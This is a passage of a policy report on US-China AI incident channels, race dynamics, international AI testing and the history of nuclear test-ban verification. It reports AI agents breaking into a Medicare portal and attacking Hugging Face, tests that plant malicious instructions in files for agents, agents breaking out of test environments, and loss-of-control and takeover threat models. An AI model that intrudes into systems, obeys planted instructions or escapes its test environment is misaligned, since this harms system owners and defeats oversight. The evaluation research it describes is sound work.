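On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

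Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second might let the drone choose on its own as long as a person had ordered the operation.

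China's account was more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article mentions neither the incident channel nor an agreement on military AI. Xi may have accepted what Bessent described without wanting to announce it, or Bessent may have made a general exchange sound more definite than it was. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

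If Bessent's account is right, the November round extended the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to military force in general, but it did not publicly fill any of the gaps in the incident channel. The next chance to do so was a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for mid-December in Miami.

### What a crisis line can do

The best-known crisis line, between Washington and Moscow, grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used a pair of teleprinters because written messages gave each side time to translate and think.

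A hotline can help two governments correct a mistake if both want to, but it can't make either of them honest. The link between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship from a carrier, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow what they were for before Soviet commanders could draw their own conclusions. In December 1979, President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan president, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited them.

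Under the 1963 agreement, leaders could decide when to use the link. A 1971 agreement specified when they had to communicate, which is closer to what an AI channel needs.

| | What calls for a message | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, in the sender's judgement | The other head of government | No deadline |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation that could risk war; worrying signals on missile-warning systems; certain planned missile launches | The other government | At once, or in advance for launches |
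| AI channel, 2026 | An "AI incident", not yet defined | Not announced | No deadline announced |

American officials have often failed to get an answer from China in a crisis. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone with authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008.

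One common explanation is that Chinese officers can't say anything until the party leadership has decided on a position. Another is that China sees hotlines as a way to make American patrols near its coast safer, when it would prefer the patrols to stop. Both reasons apply less to an AI accident. A government that warns about its own runaway agents needs someone to read the message, but it doesn't need an immediate reply. In September, though, the two governments also agreed to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible", which shows that the older problem of military communication was still unsolved.

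A warning, or the lack of one, can also change how likely the other side thinks it is that an attack was deliberate. Suppose AI agents from country B break into a power company in country A, and A's officials think there is a 30 percent chance that B's government sent them. Suppose also that B would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents, but after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, to disguise them as accidents. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.56), or 5 percent. If none arrives, it rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66 percent.

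Silence after a real accident is therefore more dangerous once both sides rely on the channel. If B warned after only 20 percent of its accidents, silence would raise A's suspicion from 30 to just 33 percent, but a warning would also reassure A less, lowering its suspicion only to 18 percent. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) emphasizes regular contact, and this calculation supports that emphasis. Frequent messages about minor events would show each side how often the other actually reports its accidents.

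B's government may also be silent because it doesn't know about the incident. If the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into had been Chinese, and OpenAI had told Washington on the day it emailed Australia, even an instant American alert would have reached Beijing 83 days after the break-in. China would have the same problem if a company was slow to report to Beijing. An effective channel between governments needs domestic rules that make developers look for incidents and report them quickly, and the existing American rules were not written for this purpose.

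### How much of a lead there is to lose

An incident channel does not require either side to slow down. David Sacks represents the view that the United States, at least, should not be asked to, because a slowdown would give China the lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. How soon China would catch up depends on how far behind it is, and the available measures of that gap conflict.

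China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

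This compares two sites, so it doesn't give the ratio between the two countries. It also doesn't directly show how many years Chinese models are behind. If a developer's largest site grew fourfold every year, a fourteenfold gap would take about 1.9 years to close, but Chinese models don't seem to be that far behind. Huxiu cites a Stanford University report from earlier in 2026 in which the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where people compare two answers. With that lead, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Huxiu calls this a gap of 2.7 percent, but that percentage is meaningless because such ratings have no natural zero.

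That figure probably understates the lead. People comparing chatbot answers may not notice which model is better at long research tasks, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Companies in both countries have also released better models since. But Chinese developers can partly make up for their lack of chips by using methods that need less computing power, renting chips abroad, or training on the outputs of American models, which is known as distillation. According to Huxiu, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in early September. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

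The United States is probably ahead by months in models and by more in the capacity to build them. An American company that stopped development entirely would soon lose its advantage in models, as Sacks fears. But it doesn't follow that a moderate slowdown, or one that China joined, would have the same effect.

### Pacing within the lead

Amodei accepts much of the premise about China but draws a different conclusion. He argues that democracies can slow down safely only as far as their lead allows. He thinks they should keep that lead by restricting China's access to chips while seeking whatever agreements they can verify.

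If the leader is L months ahead of a follower moving at full speed, and slows to a fraction g of full speed, its lead shrinks by 1 − g months each month and lasts L/(1 − g) months. In that time, the leader makes progress that would have taken gL/(1 − g) months at full speed. Slowing down therefore gives the leader exactly L extra months to make that progress.

A country with an eight-month lead can halve its speed for 16 months or stop for eight. Either way, it gains eight months for safety research before the follower catches up. It could gain more only if it lengthened its lead, for instance through chip controls, or if the follower slowed down too.

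If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, a slowdown in American progress would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. The American lead would then last longer than the formula suggests. This weakens Sacks's argument, because a follower that relies on copying can't easily take the lead. But nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying, and chip controls give China a strong reason to rely on it less.

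The controls could also make a later agreement harder. China may see a proposal to slow down together as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent, especially if the proposal comes from a country that is restricting China's supply of chips. Bessent sees no conflict between the two policies. He said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That reasoning works for a rule that requires neither side to give up much, but a limit on the speed of development would directly affect competition.

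### When self-interest favours a halt

In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, selfish governments choose a moratorium on developing superintelligence if their fear of losing control of it is strong enough. A simplified version with invented payoffs shows where the thresholds come from.

Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 1 to a state, losing it is worth −1, and nobody building superintelligence is worth 0. If control is lost, both states suffer a harm of C. The chance of losing control is 15 percent if one state builds superintelligence and 20 percent if two evenly matched states rush to build it first.

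If its rival holds back, a state that races expects 0.85 − 0.15C, which is worse than 0 when C is above about 5.7. If its rival races, holding back is worth −0.85 − 0.15C, and racing is worth −0.2C because the state is as likely to win as to lose. Holding back is then better only when C is above 17.

| Cost of losing control, compared with losing the race | What selfish states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 5.7 times as bad | Both race, although both would prefer that neither did |
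| 5.7 to 17 times as bad | Each holds back if it expects the other to; otherwise both race |
| More than 17 times as bad | Both hold back without an agreement |

The middle range is a stag hunt, so diplomacy could determine whether both sides race or both hold back. A larger lead shrinks that range. If the leader would win 80 percent of races, the follower has little to gain from racing, and once C passes 7.4 it holds back whatever the leader does. The leader then has no reason to race either. In the full model, a leader can pause alone, but this simplified version can't produce that case.

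Someone who expects the loser of a race to live under foreign domination forever may not think human extinction is far more than 17 times as bad as losing, though it might seem so to others. Someone who thinks the 15 percent is really 1 percent needs a much higher C before holding back makes sense. As with firms, the less worried side decides the outcome. If American officials put C at 10 and Chinese officials put it at 4, China races regardless, and the United States races because China does.

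This makes the views of Chinese officials important evidence. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control suggests a similar concern, though it is much milder.

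The essay appeared in a party journal and is not policy, and China would gain from persuading the United States to slow down while it is ahead, whether or not China was worried about AI. China also describes its dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), so its leaders want the technology as well as protection from it. But the essay weakens the common assumption that China would race no matter what the United States did. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that the American government may currently be the less worried of the two.

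### Threats of sabotage, and whether winning is worth it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that fear of each other could restrain the two countries even if neither fears the technology enough. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter states from making the attempt. The idea is modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate.

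Sites as large as Colossus 2 are easy to find and hard to protect, which supports the argument. Knowing when to attack is much harder. METR could not measure Anthropic's progress precisely even from inside the company, and a foreign spy would normally see less. If rivals noticed half of all attempts in time and half of their attacks worked, three out of four attempts would succeed. A state might also attack a project that posed no such danger, and an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

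If both countries came to rely on such threats, the incident channel would matter more. A fire at a data centre or a failed training run could look like sabotage, and each government would want a quick way to say that it wasn't responsible, or that its own agents had caused the damage by mistake. This would help only if the other government believed it, which would be harder when both countries' strategies included secret attacks.

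Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use the same danger to argue against racing at all. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they reason that a race for superintelligence makes sense only if it would give the winner overwhelming power. But the prospect of such power would give the loser good reason to attack before the race was over. The winner would also be trying to control an extremely powerful system it had built in a hurry, and whoever controlled that system could become a threat to the winner's own citizens. These dangers grow with the power at stake. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a stag hunt and would both do better to cooperate.

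The short lead in models supports part of this argument, because a winner with a rival only months behind would have little time to turn its advantage into lasting control and would have to use that time aggressively. But a few months could matter much more than they do today if AI greatly speeds up its own development. The argument is also about a race for overwhelming power, and governments have more ordinary reasons to want better AI. Bessent, for example, defends the American lead as protection against cyberattacks, which would be useful even if nobody won the race.

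## Joint testing and declarations among many countries

Any international limit on AI models would depend on tests whose results other countries accept. Since late 2024, a network of government institutes has been working out how to run such tests. Its members include the United States but not China. Over the same period, political leaders have signed declarations on AI safety and started a separate process at the United Nations.

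The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its stated aim is to build internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. This aim doesn't include setting limits on models or approving their release.

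### The joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises, the last of them in two parts.

| Exercise | Institutes that ran models | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Multilingual, early 2025 | Singapore, Australia, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Prompts on five kinds of harm, in up to ten languages |
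| Agents, mid-2025: leaks and fraud | Singapore, France, South Korea | Two main models, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agents, mid-2025: hacking | Britain, European Union, Australia | Two open models, unnamed | 119 hacking problems, normally ten attempts at each |

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, Britain's was 94.8 and the United States' was 96.4. The teams then compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final number from the text in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

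A gap of that size could change whether a model is found to break a rule. If a treaty barred models that score above 90 percent on a test of some dangerous skill, and the institutes' first results differed as they did in maths, Singapore would clear the model while Britain and the United States would stop it.

The reading scores differed even more, from 73.3 in Britain to 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, though no team had made an error. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. A score from basic instructions better predicts what a casual user will get. For a dangerous skill, the higher score is usually the one that matters, because a determined attacker will also refine the instructions.

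### Languages and graders

For the multilingual exercise, institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human graders found an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The paper doesn't identify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

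An AI model also graded the answers. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI grader had marked the answer acceptable.

Translation can also change what a prompt tests. The Canadian institute, which assessed the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's work no longer made sense as a test of misuse, because that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

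### Testing agents

Agents were harder to assess. In the exercise on leaks and fraud, testers asked the agent to do something harmful in some tasks, and in others they hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that it would read. Other tasks were harmless unless the agent was careless, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other passed 23 percent. Each language had only 156 tasks, so chance could move a score of 46 percent by about eight points either way and may explain many of the differences between languages. The two AI graders disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

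The pass rates also reflect more than safety, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to carry it out. Incompetence could raise its score as well. When the user's request was harmless, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even if someone had planted a malicious instruction. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

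In the hacking tests, some settings mattered much less than others. Doubling the amount of text an agent could read and write, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), helped it solve almost no extra problems. Removing a single tool made no significant difference either. But a keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one problem, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such faults are worrying in a safety test because they make a model look less capable than it is.

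### What the institutes agreed on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance recommends that evaluators always grade answers by the same criteria when comparing models, though they can vary the prompts and settings if they want to find the best each model can do. It also recommends that they check any AI grader against human judgement on a sample of answers and record every change to a test.

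These are sensible answers to the problems in the pilot and the multilingual exercise. But the guidance excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month, and a government judging the risk of another such attack would need most of what the guidance leaves out. Members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

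Some members also depend on others for their results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the difference. The documents don't show whether the two countries chose these roles. In the agent exercise, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could spot errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the grading.

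Under a future agreement, a country that can't rerun a test would have to trust whoever ran it. Adan and colleagues suggest giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead part of the work. That would be expensive, but it would make accusations of cheating easier to check.

### Whether the findings can affect a release

The network has no power to delay a model's release, and none of its exercises was designed to do so. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were all publicly available before the institutes tested them. In each exercise, the institutes were mainly studying test methods, so even a very poor score would have had no formal consequence.

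Individual members have more influence. The European Union's AI Office oversees compliance with the AI Act, and the EU code of practice for frontier developers requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The network's guidance could help regulators decide what counts as reproducible. The joint tests would then affect releases indirectly, through a law that only one member enforces.

### The Paris Call

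On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The call remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

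Developers' most concrete promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This could help with accidents like the Medicare breach, which involved an internal agent, but it doesn't commit developers to shutting down a model at any particular level of danger. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so some could comply without changing anything.

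The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not control. The French safety group CeSIA said the call is too weak to be effective.

The agreement may do more for measurement. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could also hold testing tools. They also recognised that the institutes' network could help make results comparable across countries. Outsiders will be able to check the repository more easily than most of the other promises, because they can see whether it exists and who contributes to it.

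### The United Nations

The UN process includes both the United States and China, at least formally. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups discuss policy. The panel does not cover military AI, and it writes an annual report that can inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections.

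The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the dialogue's new co-chairs use the panel's work as a "scientific compass" when planning the second meeting. That could make the discussion better informed, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can bind a government.

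On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Unlike the Paris Call, his proposal has a deadline. But he can't compel countries to meet it, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to keep up the pressure. A year is also very little time, given that the institutes' network, with ten members that are mostly allies, took 20 months to complete guidance on one common type of test.

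### Whether measurement has to come first

The pilot supports the view that countries need shared measurements before they can have shared rules. Three friendly institutes tested the same public model, and their results differed by 6.5 points until they compared their work. Between rivals, a gap like that could look like cheating. It would also be harder to resolve if the model were secret, because the developer might refuse to let a foreign government read the model's outputs.

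However, many useful rules don't depend on a score. A government doesn't need to know exactly how capable a company's models are to check whether the company has admitted evaluators, reported an incident on time or built a way to stop a training run.

Even a rule based on a score can allow for some error. If institutes' results differ by up to seven points and a score of 90 percent is considered dangerous, they can agree to act at 83 percent. This would hold back some harmless models, though fewer as measurement gradually improved. But an AI grader that disagrees with people in 41 percent of cases could make a score wrong by as much as 41 points, and a margin that wide would hold back almost every model. Measurement therefore probably has to improve before countries can set numerical limits on how agents behave, but this is no reason to delay simpler rules.

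The opposite worry is that measurement can go on indefinitely without constraining anyone. Tests keep becoming too easy as AI models improve, and the pilot's maths and reading tests were probably already too easy in 2024. Researchers can therefore always truthfully say that the methods need more work, and a government that doesn't want limits can use that as a reason to delay them. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. CAISI (2026), the American member, has said that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. This doesn't prove that anyone is stalling, since all members presumably have national interests, but nothing in the network's design would prevent stalling.

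AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators to decide before a test what decision the results will inform and which results would change it. The network's members could do this for their next exercise with agents. They might agree that if a model repeatedly broke out of its test environment, they would jointly ask the developer to delay its release. The request would still be voluntary, but a government that refused to name any result that would lead it to act could no longer say it was only waiting for better evidence.

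## How seismology research changed nuclear test ban talks

Governments argued about whether measurement has to come before agreement long before the question arose for AI. From 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a ban on nuclear weapons tests, and the talks kept returning to the problem of telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The US government funded a large research programme on this problem, and seismologists had largely solved it within a decade. But a treaty banning all tests took until 1996 and is still not in force.

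### The Geneva experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had created public pressure for a ban. The American government wanted a system for detecting cheating before it signed anything, while the Soviet government wanted the ban first and suspected that inspectors would be spies. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out how to detect violations, and Khrushchev eventually agreed. Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the Soviets saw the scientists' work as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought it would show whether a treaty was possible.

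The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, because instruments can pick up their sound waves or debris. Instruments can detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves, the vibrations that travel through the Earth. The experts had records of just one such test, an American explosion called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

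The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This network was supposed to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The experts estimated that inspectors might have to visit the remaining 20 to 100 events a year, but the delegations didn't agree on who could order an inspection.

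These estimates held for less than five months. The United States conducted more underground tests in October 1958, and in January its negotiators reported that the signals were weaker than expected from the Rainier test. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so weaker signals meant that many more earthquakes would look like a bomb. The network would now be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

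Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had meanwhile worked out how to weaken the seismic signal from an underground test. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it. If the bomb instead explodes in a large enough cavity, the walls only flex and spring back, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. In theory, this could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, enough to hide a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A US government panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more realistic.

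### One set of data, two answers

Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959 to review the new data. They split entirely along national lines, according to the historian Kai-Henrik Barth in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Soviet experts left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the seismic waves, while the Americans counted every station. For a test called Blanca, the Soviet average was magnitude 5.1 and the American average was 4.8.

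Each side also fitted its own formula for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons. The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The two agree at about 45 kilotons, but for a one-kiloton test they give 3.65 and 4.2. That gap was enough to raise the estimated number of earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton test from 3,000 (the final Soviet estimate) to 25,000 (the American one).

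Barth found no evidence that the American scientists had instructions to disagree, or that the Soviet scientists didn't believe their own arguments. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, presented the muffling theory together with Albert Latter, who opposed one. The data were too limited to rule out either interpretation. The AI safety institutes whose maths scores differed in 2024 resolved the discrepancy, but they were allies and no treaty depended on the answer.

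### Project VELA Uniform

The Defense Department began Project VELA, a research programme, in September 1959 on the Berkner panel's advice. Its VELA Uniform part covered underground tests. American seismology had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Barth says government funding grew more than thirtyfold. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. The yearly budgets it lists from 1970 to 1987 add another $262 million, not adjusted for inflation.

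Some of this money paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. Before then, seismologists used whatever instruments they had and rarely saw each other's paper records. By 1971, the network had 115 stations in 61 countries and territories, according to *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971). The instruments were identical, and each record carried a calibration signal, so seismologists could compare readings from anywhere in the network.

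The records also supported the new theory of plate tectonics, which helps explain why universities abroad were glad to have the equipment. *Seismograph diplomacy* is more critical of the network, because the Americans presented it as basic science without fully disclosing its surveillance purpose to the host countries.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Most earthquakes are easy to rule out as nuclear tests by their location. About 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more are either over 30 kilometres deep, far deeper than anyone could bury a bomb, or more than 25 kilometres out to sea.

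To tell explosions from earthquakes among the remaining events, the experts of 1958 had relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. In practice, background vibration often hid the first movement.

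A better method compares P-waves, which travel through the deep Earth and arrive first, with surface waves, which spread out along the ground. An explosion produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong P-waves. In Nevada data analysed in 1971, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times as large. This comparison could identify all of the remaining 10 percent of events.

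Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor nuclear tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Many of the figures politicians had heard during the talks turned out too pessimistic.

| | Estimate around 1960 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a network like Geneva's could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
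| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |
| Earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China each year that look like a five-kiloton test | 100 to 500 | About zero |

### The quarrel over inspections

The surface-wave method came too late for the first round of talks. In early 1961, the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. Early results from VELA helped narrow the gap. Better records lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. By the end of 1962, the Americans were asking for only eight to ten inspections, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

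Other results made the Americans less confident. In December 1961, they exploded a three-kiloton bomb in New Mexico, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it. But seismologists calculated that the bomb was about 130 kilometres deep, when it was 350 metres down. Under rules the Soviets had proposed, nobody could have inspected the site, because the event would have counted as an earthquake.

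The remaining gap between three and eight inspections a year may have mattered less than the negotiators thought. Suppose there were 12 suspicious events a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. Three inspections would catch the test 25 percent of the time and eight would catch it 67 percent of the time. But a country developing a new weapon would probably need several tests. If it held one a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one would be 76 percent with three inspections a year and over 99 percent with eight. Three inspections a year were therefore a weaker deterrent than eight, but still a considerable one.

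President Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and a comprehensive ban would probably have fallen short even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow. After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments wanted some kind of agreement. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, and it had no verification provisions because each country could watch for violations with its own equipment. Fallout dropped sharply, but over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

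### The treaties of 1974 and 1996

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The American arms control agency had recommended 75, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that seismic stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of these limits. They think the negotiators most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

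The Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, and in the meantime the US government accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. Geology explains much of the suspicion. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. By the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two sites, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would register as magnitude 6.08. A test in Nevada would have to be about 470 kilotons to produce the same reading.

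American scientists had known since the mid-1960s that they needed to correct for this effect. The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have helped them work out the size of the correction, but only after ratification, so the exchange didn't happen until 1988. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared over the limit, but by no more than the expected random error.

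Negotiations on a complete ban resumed in Geneva in 1994. The conference there could adopt a treaty only by consensus, which it failed to reach, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote in September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty's monitoring system is designed to have 337 facilities, which detect vibrations in the ground, oceans and air and sample the air for radioactive material. Its seismic networks have 170 stations, as many as the system discussed in Geneva in 1960.

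The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), says that 307 facilities were certified by February 2026 and that the system can identify tests down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, a tenth of the Geneva experts' target. By then 178 countries had ratified the treaty, but it takes effect only when all 44 countries on a list have done so. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that nine of the 44 had not, and that the United States, Russia and China are among those still refusing.

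In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret muffled test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded". The monitoring system had recorded two events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too small for the CTBTO to say what caused them. The treaty provides ways to investigate such a dispute, but nobody can use them until it is in force. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that in September the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests.

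Muffling therefore remains a problem 67 years after the Geneva delegates argued about it, but a much smaller one. Richards's *Szilard Prize Lecture* cites a 2002 US National Academy of Sciences finding that no country can confidently hide an underground test above one or two kilotons.

### What the case proves

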